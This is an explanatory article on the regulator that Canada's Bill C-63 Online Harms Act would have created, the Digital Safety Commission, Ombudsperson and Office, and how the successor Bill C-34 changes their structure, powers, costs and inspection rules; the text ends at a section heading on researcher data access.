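# The planned structure and powers of Canada's Digital Safety Commission, Ombudsperson and Digital Safety Office

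## What was Bill C-63, and why did it propose a new regulator?

Bill C-63 was a Canadian government bill, introduced in February 2024, that would have made social media companies answerable for how they handle harmful material on their services. Part 1 of the bill would have enacted the Online Harms Act, which would have created three federal bodies. The Digital Safety Commission of Canada, the regulator, would have enforced the Act, investigated certain complaints and helped to develop standards for online safety. The Digital Safety Ombudsperson of Canada would have supported users and argued for the public interest on systemic problems, but would have had no power to give companies orders. The Digital Safety Office of Canada would have supplied both with staff. None of the three exists, because the bill died in January 2025 without getting past second reading, the stage at which the House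 of Commons debates a bill's principle.

Bill C-63's successor, Bill C-34, has been before Parliament since June 2026 and keeps much of its design, so the older text still matters. C-63 would also have amended the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act to deal with hate, but those amendments are separate from the three bodies.

### Which services the Act would have covered

Section 2 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) defines a social media service as a website or application, accessible in Canada, whose primary purpose is to let users communicate across provincial or national borders by sharing content. The definition includes live-streaming services and pornography sites where users share the content. Only a "regulated service" would have had duties, and section 3 set out two ways to become one. Usually, a service would have qualified by size. The Governor in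 Council (the federal cabinet acting formally through the Governor General) would have set a threshold number of users for each type of service, and every service at or above it would have been regulated. Cabinet could also have designated a smaller service by name, if satisfied that there was a significant risk of harmful content being accessible there. The Act calls the person or company running a regulated service its "operator".

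The bill doesn't specify how many users a service needs to be regulated. Facebook would surely have exceeded any plausible threshold, but whether a mid-sized forum was covered would have depended on a regulation that cabinet never had the chance to write. To apply the threshold, section 4 would have let the Commission demand data on user numbers from any social media service, including one that turned out to be too small to regulate.

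The bill did not cover private communication. Section 5 excluded any service on which users cannot reach "a potentially unlimited number of users not determined by the user", and section 6 applied the same test to individual features. On a regulated service, the Act would have covered public posts, but not direct messages or group chats whose members the sender had picked. As worded, it would also have covered channels that anyone could join.

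Under section 7, the Act would not have required operators to search their services proactively for harmful content. As an exception, the Commission could have made regulations requiring operators to use technology to stop users from uploading content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor. This presumably meant checking uploads against databases of known abuse images, though the bill did not specify a method.

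### Seven kinds of harmful content

"Harmful content" had a closed definition with seven categories:

- intimate content communicated without consent, including convincing deepfakes as well as real recordings;
- content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor, a long definition that runs from images of abuse to material likely to expose someone as the child in an old image;
- content that induces a child to harm themselves, through self-injury, disordered eating or suicide;
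- content used to bully a child, where it could seriously damage the child's health and there is reason to suspect an aim of threatening, intimidating or humiliating;
- content that foments hatred, meaning that it expresses detestation or vilification of people on a ground such as race or religion and is likely to stir up the same in others;
- content that incites violence;
- content that incites violent extremism or terrorism, which has to have a political, religious or ideological purpose and an intention to intimidate or denounce the public or to coerce someone.

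Content would not have fallen into the hatred category merely because it expressed dislike or humiliated, hurt or offended somebody.

The Act's takedown rules would have applied only to intimate content communicated without consent and content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor. Operators would have had to reduce the risk that users saw content involving hatred, bullying, self-harm, violence or terrorism, but the takedown rules would not have required them to delete any particular post of that kind.

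### What operators would have had to do

The Act would have given operators four duties. The duty to act responsibly (sections 54 to 63) would have required measures adequate to mitigate the risk that users would be exposed to harmful content. The duty to protect children (sections 64 to 66) would have required operators to build in the child-safety design features set out in regulations. The duty to make certain content inaccessible (sections 67 to 71) would have required them to block removable content for everyone in Canada, normally within 24 hours. The duty to keep records (section 72) would have required them to keep the records needed to check their compliance. The Government of Canada's web page *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* lists only the first three duties, although a regulator could hardly check compliance with those three without records.

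The scheme's central duty was to act responsibly, which required operators to take "adequate" measures, a deliberately loose standard. Section 55 listed the factors the Commission would weigh in judging adequacy: how well the measures worked, the size of the service, the operator's technical and financial capacity, whether the measures were discriminatory, and anything else added by regulation. It also said that operators did not have to adopt measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limited users' expression. Beyond this general standard, operators would have had to publish user guidelines, provide tools for blocking other users and flagging content, name a contact person to hear complaints, and label certain harmful content that bots had made prominent.

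They would also have had to file a digital safety plan with the Commission. Despite its name, the plan would have been largely a report on what the operator had already done. It would have included the operator's own assessment of the risks on its service, its measures against them and its evidence that the measures worked. It would also have covered the staff and money the operator used, the amount of harmful content it had found and a summary of any research it had conducted into harmful content or risky design features. The public would have seen a version without trade secrets and other confidential business information.

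Under the takedown duty, an operator would have had 24 hours, unless regulations set another period, to make an initial assessment of any post that a user flagged as removable content. It could dismiss the flag as trivial, frivolous, vexatious, made in bad faith or a needless repeat of an earlier one. Otherwise it had to block the post, and then give the person who posted it and the person who flagged it a chance to make their case. The operator then had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the post was removable content, and either user could ask it to reconsider. A sincere but mistaken flag would therefore often have been enough to take a lawful post down temporarily. That risk seems defensible for material as damaging as child abuse images, and it probably helps explain why the drafters kept the list of removable content so short.

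### Where the idea of a regulator came from

Before 2024, the Criminal Code already covered child pornography, hate propaganda and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and a 2011 statute required internet services to report child pornography. These laws dealt mostly with the people responsible for the content, and mostly after the fact. When it announced C-34, the Government of Canada (2026) said there is "very little that requires online services to prevent harm".

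Earlier advice, from 2021 and 2022, points to the same gap. *Bill C-63*, the Library of Parliament's summary of the bill (Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues, 2024), describes a House of Commons committee's study of Pornhub and similar sites. In February 2021, the committee urged the government to look for ways to hold platforms liable for failing to delete child sexual abuse material or prevent its upload. The summary also reports that police recorded 15,630 online sexual offences against children between 2014 and 2022, and received 2,524 reports of intimate images shared online without consent in 2022 alone. These figures include only incidents that reached the police, and they don't measure how many a duty on platforms would have prevented.

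The government published its first detailed plan in July 2021, in a technical paper for consultation. It covered five kinds of content: child sexual exploitation, terrorist content, incitement to violence, hate speech and intimate images shared without consent. Platforms would have had to take all reasonable measures to identify such content, and to report some of it to the police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. A Digital Safety Commissioner with powers of inspection would have overseen their moderation, and a separate Digital Recourse Council would have ruled on complaints about moderation decisions. According to OFOVC's *Submission to the Department of Canadian Heritage on the Proposed Approach* (2021), a filing by the federal ombudsman's office for victims of crime, these two and an advisory board were to make up a Digital Safety Commission of Canada, a name that C-63 later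 reused.

Most respondents liked the idea of regulation, but many disliked this version of it. Benmoussa and colleagues report that these respondents worried about free expression, privacy and the effect on marginalized groups, and objected in particular to the focus on moderating content and to the reports to police and intelligence services.

In March 2022 the government appointed a twelve-member expert advisory group to rework the plan. The group mainly recommended regulating risk through a "duty to act responsibly", which would require companies to identify the risks their services posed, reduce them and report how they had done so. The experts wanted a regulator with strong audit and enforcement powers and enough resources to use them. They also asked for a specific duty to protect children, an appeals process within each platform, and an ombudsperson independent of government, platforms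 and law enforcement.

A citizens' assembly, convened by the heritage minister to review the experts' advice, met in Ottawa from 15 to 19 June 2022, days after the experts had finished. Its members were chosen by a lottery that aimed to reflect the Canadian population. Its 43 recommendations included an arm's-length regulator and an ombudsperson, though its agreement with the experts is less striking because it was reviewing their advice. Still, people at 19 government roundtables later that year also broadly supported an independent regulator, though they were uneasy about any role for the police.

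C-63 adopted much of this. The experts' "duty to act responsibly" became the title of section 54, and the two categories of harmful content added since 2021, bullying and inducing self-harm, both concern children. The bill dropped the general obligation to look for harmful content and the broad reporting to police and intelligence services. Instead, operators that took down content inciting violence or terrorism would have had to preserve it for a year. The bill also dropped the Recourse Council and gave the Commission a much narrower version of its work, hearing complaints only about removable content. It included the Ombudsperson, but the office's holder would have served at cabinet's pleasure, which is hard to reconcile with the independence from government that the experts wanted.

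The move from content to risk also strengthened the case for a regulator. A court can decide whether a given image is illegal. But to judge whether a company's measures are adequate for a service of its size, somebody has to read its plans, compare it with other companies and check for changes the next year, and no existing Canadian body had that job.

### From C-63 to C-34

Arif Virani, then justice minister, introduced C-63 on 26 February 2024. Members of Parliament were debating it at second reading on 23 September, as the speeches collected in openparliament.ca's *An Act to enact the Online Harms Act* show, and it never left that stage. In December Virani announced that the government would split the bill, so that the measures on platforms and child protection could go ahead without the more contested ones on hate. Time ran out. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament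 on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice, ending the session and the bill with it. (The Government of Canada attributes the bill's death to a dissolution in January, but the dissolution came in March.)

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would enact two statutes, a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists essentially the same seven kinds of harmful content as C-63. C-34 also covers AI chatbots and would set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with exemptions for services that protect children well enough. In *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), the digital rights group OpenMedia said that the bill repeats much of Part 1 of C-63 but could reach well beyond it, to services such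 as cloud storage and gaming.

C-34 has already advanced further through Parliament than C-63 did. The House debated it on several days in October, including 29 October (House of Commons of Canada, *Debates (Hansard) No. 158*, 2026). By 5 November it had passed second reading and was before the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian media policy blog MediaPolicy.ca, reported that one day of public testimony remained on 5 December and that the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year. Miller has repeatedly told the committee that he is open to changes. The blog's author doubts that he means it, and because the government now has a majority, the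 minister can largely decide which amendments succeed.

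## How would the three bodies have been set up, and who would have controlled them?

Cabinet would have appointed everyone who ran the three bodies. The Commission's members, who would have made the decisions that bound companies, would have had protected terms. Cabinet could have dismissed the Ombudsperson and the Office's chief executive more easily, because they would have kept their posts only as long as cabinet wanted them there. These arrangements are in sections 10 to 53 of the Online Harms Act, in the text of Bill C-63 on the House of Commons of Canada website.

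| | Commission | Ombudsperson | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three to five full-time members | One full-time official | A chief executive and public servants |
| Who chooses | Cabinet; both Houses approve the Chairperson | Cabinet | Cabinet picks the chief executive, on the minister's recommendation |
| Term | Up to five years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable (chief executive) |
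| Removal | Only for cause | At any time | At any time (chief executive) |
| Main work | Enforcing the Act, writing regulations | Helping users, raising systemic problems | Staffing the other two |
| Power over operators | Orders and penalties | None | Only what the Commission delegates |

### The Commission and its Chairperson

Section 12 allowed the Commission to have as few as three members, although press reports often said it would have five. Members would have served "during good behaviour", the traditional term meaning that the government could remove them only for cause. Section 13 required cabinet to stagger their terms so that, where possible, no more than half ended in the same calendar year. A new government would therefore have struggled to replace the whole Commission at once. It would still have had some influence over the existing members, because cabinet alone decided whether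 to renew their terms. Members had to be citizens or permanent residents and work full time, but the Act did not require any particular expertise.

Only the Chairperson needed Parliament's approval, by a resolution of both the House of Commons and the Senate. That vote mattered because the Chairperson could have chosen who decided a case. Sections 19 to 22 let the Chairperson direct the Commission's work, write its rules of procedure, and authorize a single member or a committee to use any of its powers. Sections 10 to 28 set no quorum, so the Chairperson could have given a contested case to one chosen colleague. The government of 2024 had no majority in the Commons, so it would have needed another party's support to win the vote there.

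The Commission could also have delegated work to the Office's employees, after consulting the chief executive. Section 25 reserved only four powers for the Commission's members: submitting reports to the minister or cabinet, making regulations, issuing compliance orders under section 94, and delegating powers. As the section was worded, staff could have ruled on individual complaints about removable content, which makes sense if thousands arrive. They could also have decided whether a company had committed a violation. This is a bit odd, because section 104 let whoever made that decision also order the company to take, or stop taking, any measure to ensure compliance, which is very close to the kind of order reserved for the members.

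### An Ombudsperson without a caseload

Under section 37, the Ombudsperson could have gathered information, for instance by asking users and victims about their experience, publicized problems, and directed people to help. This differs from the usual role of an ombudsperson, who investigates people's complaints and recommends a remedy. The section gave the Ombudsperson no power to settle a user's dispute or demand documents from an operator. However, section 135 allowed the Commission to share information it had collected, including confidential business information, so the Ombudsperson would not have had to rely only on what people volunteered.

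The Ombudsperson's main tool would have been publicity, and some of the problems most worth publicizing might have been the government's own, such as a user threshold that left out a dangerous service. The Ombudsperson could have published findings without asking the minister, but would have served "during pleasure", meaning that cabinet could have ended the appointment without showing cause. It's hard to say how much this would have inhibited a determined person.

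### The Office and its chief executive

The Office would have employed the other two bodies' staff under the ordinary public service hiring law. Its chief executive would have had the rank of a deputy head, the official who runs a government department, and could also have been dismissed by the government at any time.

This created a risk because the chief executive, whom cabinet could dismiss at will, would have supervised the people investigating cases for a Commission whose members cabinet could not dismiss at will. Section 45 partly addressed this by barring the chief executive from giving employees directions about "any particular decision, order or recommendation" of the Commission or the Ombudsperson. That rule would have prohibited an instruction to drop a case against a particular platform, but probably not a decision to assign fewer people to investigations in general. The Act also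 gave the Commission no say in choosing the chief executive.

### Who would have written the rules

Cabinet would mostly have decided which companies the Act covered and when, while the Commission would mostly have decided what those companies had to do. Cabinet could have set the user thresholds, set the charges that operators paid (section 139) and changed the time limits for taking down content (section 141). It could have defined "significant psychological or physical harm", which determined part of what went into a digital safety plan, and decided how to calculate a company's global revenue for penalties. Cabinet could also have chosen when each part of the Act took effect (section 143).

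Section 140 lists the Commission's own regulation-making powers in 25 paragraphs. Many concern administrative details, such as how long operators must keep records, but others would have let the Commission decide much of what the law required. For example, section 56 would have required operators to adopt whatever risk-reduction measures the regulations named. The duty to protect children would have required almost nothing until the Commission specified design features such as parental controls and privacy settings.

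The Commission would have had to publish each proposed regulation in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal, and give operators and others a reasonable chance to comment. It would not have had to publish a revised proposal, even if the changes were major. The publication rule did not cover the guidelines and codes of conduct that section 26 allowed.

Section 27 required the Commission to consider freedom of expression, equality, privacy, and the needs and perspectives of Indigenous peoples whenever it made regulations or issued guidance. The section set no weighting for these factors and did not apply to orders in individual cases. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms would have bound the Commission regardless, but a company or user would normally have had to go to court to enforce the Charter.

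### What the minister could ask for, and what Parliament would have seen

The responsible minister, by default the minister of Canadian heritage, would have had several ways to obtain information and some influence over the Commission's agenda:

- Section 28 let cabinet require the Commission to hold hearings or write reports on anything within its mandate.
- Section 132 let the minister request a report from the Commission or the Ombudsperson on any matter within their mandates.
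- Section 136 made the Commission get the minister's approval for agreements with federal departments and agencies.
- Section 138 let the minister demand information, other than personal information, that would help cabinet make regulations or keep the Act up to date. This could include companies' trade secrets, which the minister would have had to keep confidential.

None of these provisions would have let the minister tell the Commission how to decide a case. The minister could also have named a temporary Ombudsperson or chief executive if either post fell vacant, for up to 90 days or longer with cabinet approval.

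The Commission and the Ombudsperson would each have submitted an annual report to the minister within three months of the end of the fiscal year, and the minister would have had 15 sitting days to put it before both Houses. The Commission's report would have had to cover complaints, orders, inspections and agreements with departments. The minister would also have had to arrange a review of the whole Act within five years, then every five years after that. Parliament would have approved the Chairperson's appointment but would have had no vote on how the Commission used its powers.

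Bill C-63 also set out how the Digital Safety Commission would work with a second proposed regulator, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. A minister could have designated this commissioner under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which was introduced in 2022. If both laws had come into force, the Commission would have had to give the commissioner any information it reasonably believed relevant to enforcing the AI law. The two could also have published joint research with the minister's approval, and would have had to consult each other and the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). Both bills died in the same prorogation.

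### What the bodies would have cost

*The Online Harms Act* (2024), a 4 July costing note by the Parliamentary Budget Officer, Parliament's independent fiscal analyst, estimated that the three bodies would cost $201 million to operate over five years. By the end of that period, they would have had the equivalent of 330 full-time employees. The estimate excludes any income from penalties, fines or charges.

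To get there, the Budget Officer worked out what federal agencies with between 100 and 1,000 staff spend per employee, excluding unusual ones such as the space agency. The note then applied that average to a staffing plan from the heritage department. The department had produced cost projections of its own, in a letter to the Budget Officer that Canadian Heritage (2024) sent in June. They start later but climb higher:

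| Fiscal year | Budget Officer, $ millions | Canadian Heritage, $ millions | Staff (Canadian Heritage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | 32 | 20.7 | 93 |
| 2026–27 | 51 | 63.2 | 244 |
| 2027–28 | 56 | 70.3 | 330 |
| 2028–29 | 57 | 69.9 | 330 |
| Total | 201 | about 224 | |

Of the 330 staff, the department counted 16 under the Commission, 53 under the Ombudsperson and 261 under the Office. It modelled these figures mostly on Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and called them a "rough order of magnitude". It had no forecast of complaints or investigations on which to base them. The Parliamentary Budget Officer started from the same headcount, so comparing the two cost estimates tests the costing but not the number of staff. Separately, the 2024 federal budget set aside $20 million over three years, partly for a team of up to 12 people to do preparatory work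 before the bill passed.

Section 139 would have let cabinet charge social media operators for some or all of the three bodies' costs, with exemptions for operators that could not afford the charges, and would have let the Office spend the money. Penalties would have gone to the federal treasury, so the Commission could not have increased its own budget by fining more companies. If cabinet had chosen not to impose charges, the three bodies would have relied on money that the government proposed and Parliament approved each year.

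### Too much discretion, or too little independence?

University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist called the Commission the bill's "biggest red flag" in *My First Take on the Online Harms Act*, published the day C-63 appeared. He thought the bill was much better than the 2021 plan, but objected that one body could write regulations, investigate companies, rule on content and impose penalties of up to 6% of global revenue. He wrote that the Commission had "the feel of a new CRTC funded by the tech companies" and wanted effective ways to oversee it.

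The usual argument for a body like the Digital Safety Commission is that a minister might otherwise decide which safety measures were adequate, and ministers have an interest in what people say about them online. The European Union had the same concern. Benmoussa and colleagues report that the European Commission expects the national regulators that enforce the EU's Digital Services Act to take no instructions from their governments. There is also a practical case for leaving detail to regulations, because services differ greatly and change quickly, and a regulator can revise a rule about flagging tools without waiting for Parliament to amend a statute.

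The government has defended C-34 on practical grounds. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the newer bill leaves to cabinet or the Commission. One of these is what a platform must do to earn an exemption from the minimum age of 16. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, was asked about this in the House and said that protecting children meant having a regulator in place that could write "precisely these guidelines". Another MP claimed that settling everything in the Act would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist found implausible.

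The defence is stronger for how a reporting button should work, where Parliament has no special insight, than for whether a 15-year-old may have an account, which is a political question. Parliament could add a few sentences of criteria for the exemption without making the bill unmanageable. Miller seems to accept part of this, having told the House that the committee might set those criteria itself. The more decisions Parliament leaves open, the more it matters who appoints the people who will make them.

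### What C-34 keeps and changes

The House of Commons of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the text of C-34 at first reading, keeps the Commission's basic form. The Commission would still have three to five full-time members, who would serve staggered, renewable terms of up to five years and could be removed only for cause. Cabinet would gain the power to suspend a member with pay in "exceptional circumstances", such as an allegation of serious misconduct, while it considers removing them. The bill sets no time limit on a suspension.

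C-34 has no Ombudsperson and no separate Office. The Commission would take over the Ombudsperson's tasks, so it would support users and advocate for the public interest as well as enforce the law. This gives the work to a body with real powers and probably saves money. But the Commission would have to campaign on systemic problems and then judge fairly whether particular companies had caused them. Users would also lose an official who could criticize the regulator from outside, though the one proposed in 2024 would have had little protection.

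The Chairperson would also be chief executive, hiring and supervising the staff. This would make the Commission more independent in one respect than it was under C-63, because cabinet could no longer dismiss the head of its staff at will. C-34 also lets the Commission as a whole, not the Chairperson alone, make procedural rules and set up divisions. But it drops section 45's ban on directing staff about particular decisions, since the same person would manage the staff and help make the decisions.

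Parliament would also no longer vote on the Chairperson. Cabinet would designate one of the members, and the bill does not specify whether it could later designate a different member. The power to make compliance orders is no longer on the list of powers that the Commission must keep, so the Commission could delegate it to a single member or an employee.

Section 23 of the proposed Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act gives the Chairperson all of the Commission's powers, including the power to make regulations, until at least two other members are in office. Geist criticized this in June 2026. A temporary rule like this could help a new agency rent offices and hire people before its board is complete, but it's much harder to see why one person should be able to write binding national rules in the meantime. C-34 sets no deadline for appointing the other members.

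Before making rules on age verification, the Commission would now have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and explain why if it rejected a recommendation. The first review of the Digital Safety Act would come within three years instead of five. The minister's powers to request reports and information would stay much the same. A new power would let Cabinet extend parts of the Act to new categories of online service that pose a significant risk to children, but only if the Commission recommended it, and the Commission could study only the services that the minister had told it to study.

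Matt Hatfield, the executive director of OpenMedia, asked the heritage committee on 17 November 2026 to make the Commission more independent. According to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the group complains that the Commission would have less structural independence than the Privacy Commissioner and less financial independence than the CRTC. It wants the Commission to need a full quorum of commissioners before it can act, MPs of all parties to be able to vet nominees, and a committee to review the most consequential regulations. OpenMedia regards C-34 as better than the "deeply flawed" C-63, but C-63's appointment process was closer to what the group wants.

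Collins (2026), in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, reported in October that two opposition parties, the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois, wanted more transparency about the regulator, and that the Conservative MP Rachael Thomas saw "big questions" about the scope of its authority. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, wants Parliament to reject the bill, partly because the Commission would lack "meaningful accountability to Parliament" (JCCF, 2026). This criticism is fair about Parliament's control over the Commission, but too strong if it means that MPs would learn nothing, since C-34 keeps the annual reports.

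### A second job: enforcing privacy law

The Commission may gain more responsibilities before it is set up. C-34 provides for it to take on duties under other Acts, and another government bill from June 2026, Bill C-36, would make it responsible for enforcing new privacy rules for the private sector. (An unrelated Bill C-36, from 2021, dealt with hate speech and died that August.) In *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*, Taylor (2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, explained the choice by pointing to years of calls for a standalone technology regulator with stronger powers to impose penalties, and said the government wanted "a robust commission".

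The job now belongs to the Privacy Commissioner, an Agent of Parliament, who answers to Parliament and not to a minister. Geist calls the transfer "unprecedented among peer countries" and thinks it needed extended public consultation first. A single regulator might well handle some conflicts better than two. Age checks, for example, protect children by collecting personal information from everyone, and one body could weigh child safety against privacy. But the Commission would be enforcing privacy law against companies that had collected the information to satisfy the Commission's own rules.

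## How could the Commission have investigated, held hearings and given orders?

The Commission could have acted on a single post or on the way a whole service worked. Anyone in Canada could have complained about removable content, and the Commission could have had it taken down quickly. If the problem was an operator's safety measures, the Commission would have had to gather evidence and then order the operator to make changes.

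### One complaint about an intimate image

Suppose a woman finds that a former partner has posted a nude photograph of her on a large social media site. Under section 81 of the Online Harms Act, in the House of Commons of Canada's text of C-63, she could have complained to the Commission without first flagging the photo to the site. A friend or a stranger could also have complained.

The Commission would first have decided whether to dismiss the complaint. It would have had to do so on the same grounds as an operator dismissing a flag, such as bad faith or needless repetition. A sincere complaint would usually have passed this test, even if it was weak. The Commission would then have had to order the operator to block the photo for everyone in Canada "without delay" and to keep it blocked until the Commission reached a decision.

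The order would therefore have come before the poster had a chance to respond. The operator had to tell the poster that it had blocked the photo, and ask for permission to give the Commission the poster's contact information. If the poster refused or ignored the request, the Commission might have had no way to reach them, and section 83 required it to notify and hear the poster only if it had contact information. A former partner who had committed a crime would have had good reason to keep quiet. But so might a sex worker who had posted her own picture and did not want a government agency to know who she was. (The Act does not define contact information, so an anonymous email address might have been enough.)

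The justice minister's Charter Statement on C-63, put before the House of Commons on 30 May 2024, describes how the bill might affect constitutional rights. According to the statement, people who posted content would not have had to identify themselves or take part in the process, and the most serious consequence they could have faced under the Act was losing the post.

The complainant and the poster could then have argued about whether the photo met the definition. The operator would have had no such right, though section 84 would have obliged it to give the Commission any information needed for the investigation, except personal information. If somebody else had made the complaint, the woman in the photo would have had no right to be heard either, even though her consent was the main issue.

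To make the block permanent, the Commission needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that the photo was intimate content communicated without consent. In *Mugesera v. Canada* (2005), an immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada described this standard as more than suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities. The definition of intimate content required even less. For a real photo, it only had to be reasonable to *suspect* that the woman had expected privacy when someone took it and that she did not consent to its being shared. Erring toward blocking seems right when the alternative is leaving someone's nude photo online, but some people who post lawful adult content would have had it blocked.

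If the Commission found no reasonable grounds, its order would have lapsed, although the operator could have kept the photo down under its own rules. Even under a permanent order, people outside Canada could still have seen the photo, and a copy on another service would have needed another complaint.

Operators had 24 hours to deal with a flag, but sections 81 to 85 set no deadline for the Commission's first assessment or final decision. The Commission could have set its own time limits by regulation. Without them, an abusive image might have stayed up while the complaint waited, and a lawful one might have stayed blocked for months. Benmoussa and colleagues write that the Commission could review its decision only once, but these sections do not provide for any review.

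C-34 would stop people from complaining directly to the Commission. Section 68 of its Digital Safety Act, on the Parliament of Canada website, bars a complaint unless the person has used their "best efforts" to get the platform to act, by flagging the content and asking for reconsideration. This should keep many simple cases away from a new and probably overloaded regulator, and a platform that acts on a flag can block an image faster than the Commission could. But if the platform ignores or wrongly rejects the flag, the person may have to ask the same company again while the image stays up. The Commission could soften the rule because it would write the regulations defining "best efforts".

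The procedure would still cover only social media. Someone shown in a fake nude image produced by a chatbot could use the procedure only after the image appeared on a regulated social media service.

### Reports that led to no takedown

A parent who found posts encouraging anorexia could not have used this procedure, but could have made a "submission" under section 78. That section let anyone in Canada make a submission about any kind of harmful content or about an operator's safety measures. The Commission did not have to investigate or reply. It could have passed the submission on to the operator or published information about it, as long as it protected the sender's identity. Anything it published also had to hide which service the submission was about, so it could not have used this section to warn parents about a particular app.

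Submissions would still have been useful as evidence. A hundred similar reports about one service might have led the Commission to inspect it and order changes to its recommendation system, even if the reported posts stayed up.

Some of the best evidence would have come from people inside the companies. Under section 79, an operator's employee who made a submission could ask the Commission to keep their name and identifying details confidential. A Commission member or official who leaked this information could be fined up to $5,000, or $10,000 for a repeat offence. The section covered only the operator's own employees, so it left out the many content moderators who work for outside contractors. The Act also did not forbid employers to dismiss whistleblowers they had identified. C-34 keeps the confidentiality rule and also lets people make submissions about chatbots.

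### Witnesses, evidence and hearings

Section 86 gave the Commission some of the powers of a superior court, both for investigating complaints and for checking whether operators complied with the Act. It could have summoned people and made them testify under oath and produce documents. These powers would have been much harder to enforce against people and companies outside Canada, such as an executive in California who ignored a summons.

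The Commission could have accepted any evidence it saw fit, including evidence that a court would exclude. Section 87 would have exempted it from "any legal or technical rules of evidence" and required it to work as informally and quickly as fairness and natural justice allowed. The Commission could have relied on a screenshot without calling the person who took it, or on a second-hand account of what an engineer had said. Many Canadian tribunals work like this. The approach suits complainants who have no lawyer, but it is less favourable to a company facing an expensive order based on an anonymous employee's account.

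The Commission could have held a hearing on a complaint or any question of compliance, but did not have to. Section 88 made hearings public by default, though the Commission could have closed all or part of a hearing to protect victims, someone's privacy, national security, trade secrets or information that might harm a company's competitive position if disclosed. It could also have closed a hearing if it thought doing so "would be in the public interest".

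Closing a hearing while a victim of child abuse testifies is easy to justify. The commercial exceptions are more worrying, because a platform could claim that disclosing almost anything about its ranking system would help competitors. The Charter Statement says the Commission could have closed only as much of a hearing as necessary. Section 88 does not include that limit, so it would have had to come from the Charter's protection of open proceedings.

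### Inspections instead of audits

The 2022 expert group had asked for a regulator with strong audit powers. The Online Harms Act provides for inspections and never uses the word "audit", but three of its provisions together could have served much the same purpose. In its digital safety plan, an operator would have set out what it claimed to be doing. Section 72 would have required it to keep the records needed to check those claims, and inspectors could have read them. If an operator reported in its plan that moderators handled most flags within a day, for example, an inspector could have asked for the logs.

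The Commission would have checked platforms only when it chose to. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. C-63 had no such requirement, so the depth of the checks would have depended on the Commission's staff and budget.

Section 91 would have let inspectors enter any place where they had reasonable grounds to believe there was something relevant to checking or ensuring compliance, even if they did not suspect a breach. They could have used the computers there, copied files and taken documents away, and everyone present would have had to give them reasonable help. They could also have accessed a computer system remotely. If the system was not open to the public, the person in charge would have had to know about the access, but their consent would not have been needed, and the inspector could have stayed connected only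 as long as necessary.

Section 93 would probably have been more important in practice. It would have let an inspector demand any documents or information the inspector considered necessary from "any person" who had them. That could have included a contractor or a cloud storage company as well as the operator. Most of the information a regulator wants from a social media company is on servers, often in another country, and a written demand is easier than a visit.

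### Entering an office without a warrant

Inspectors would have needed a warrant or the occupant's consent to enter a home, but not an office. The power to enter offices without either raised a question under section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable search or seizure. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), a case about a search of a newspaper's offices under competition law, the Supreme Court held that a search without prior authorization is presumed to be unreasonable.

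The Court has since been more lenient with regulators. In *R. v. McKinlay Transport* (1990), it upheld the power of tax officials to demand business records. In *Comité paritaire de l'industrie de la chemise v. Potash* (1994), it upheld a Quebec law that let labour inspectors enter workplaces and examine payrolls without a warrant. A business in a regulated industry has to expect some inspection, and inspectors would miss many breaches if they needed evidence of one before they could look.

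The Charter Statement defends C-63 in much the same way, without naming any cases. It adds that the inspection powers were for checking compliance, and that police investigating an offence would have needed to use the usual tools of criminal investigation, such as a warrant. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for tax audits in *R. v. Jarvis* (2002). The distinction could have been hard to maintain under C-63, because some acts, such as misleading an inspector, could have been either a violation or an offence.

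Section 91 would probably have survived a challenge over ordinary business records such as payroll, which reveal little about customers' private lives. The argument is weaker for information about users, because a platform's files can show who posted something, who reported it and from where. On 1 March 2024, four days after the government introduced C-63, the Supreme Court held in *R. v. Bykovets* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses. That was a criminal case, and a court might treat a regulator differently. Still, the Act put no limit on inspectors like the one in section 84, which stopped the Commission from demanding personal information from an operator.

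C-34 largely removes the objection about entry. Under sections 78 and 79 of its Digital Safety Act, in the House of Commons' first-reading text, an inspector would need a warrant or the occupant's consent to enter any place, including remotely. To issue a warrant, a justice of the peace would have to be satisfied that entry was necessary and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the place contained something relevant, but the inspector still would not have to show that anyone had broken the law.

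C-34 gives less protection than C-63 in two respects. An inspector seeking a warrant for a home would no longer have to show that the occupant had refused entry or was likely to. C-34 also drops the rule that the person in charge must know about remote access. Since a justice can issue the warrant without hearing from the company, an inspector might be able to access its systems secretly unless the justice forbade it.

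Section 80 keeps the power to demand documents and information without a warrant, so the concern about users' data remains. In June 2026, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned of the "limitless powers" that C-34 would give the government and the new regulator. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms calls the Commission's powers "sweeping and largely undefined". "Sweeping" is fair for section 80, but C-34 defines the investigative powers in some detail, and those that need a warrant are not limitless. The criticism applies better to the many duties that the bill leaves to regulations.

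### Giving researchers access to data

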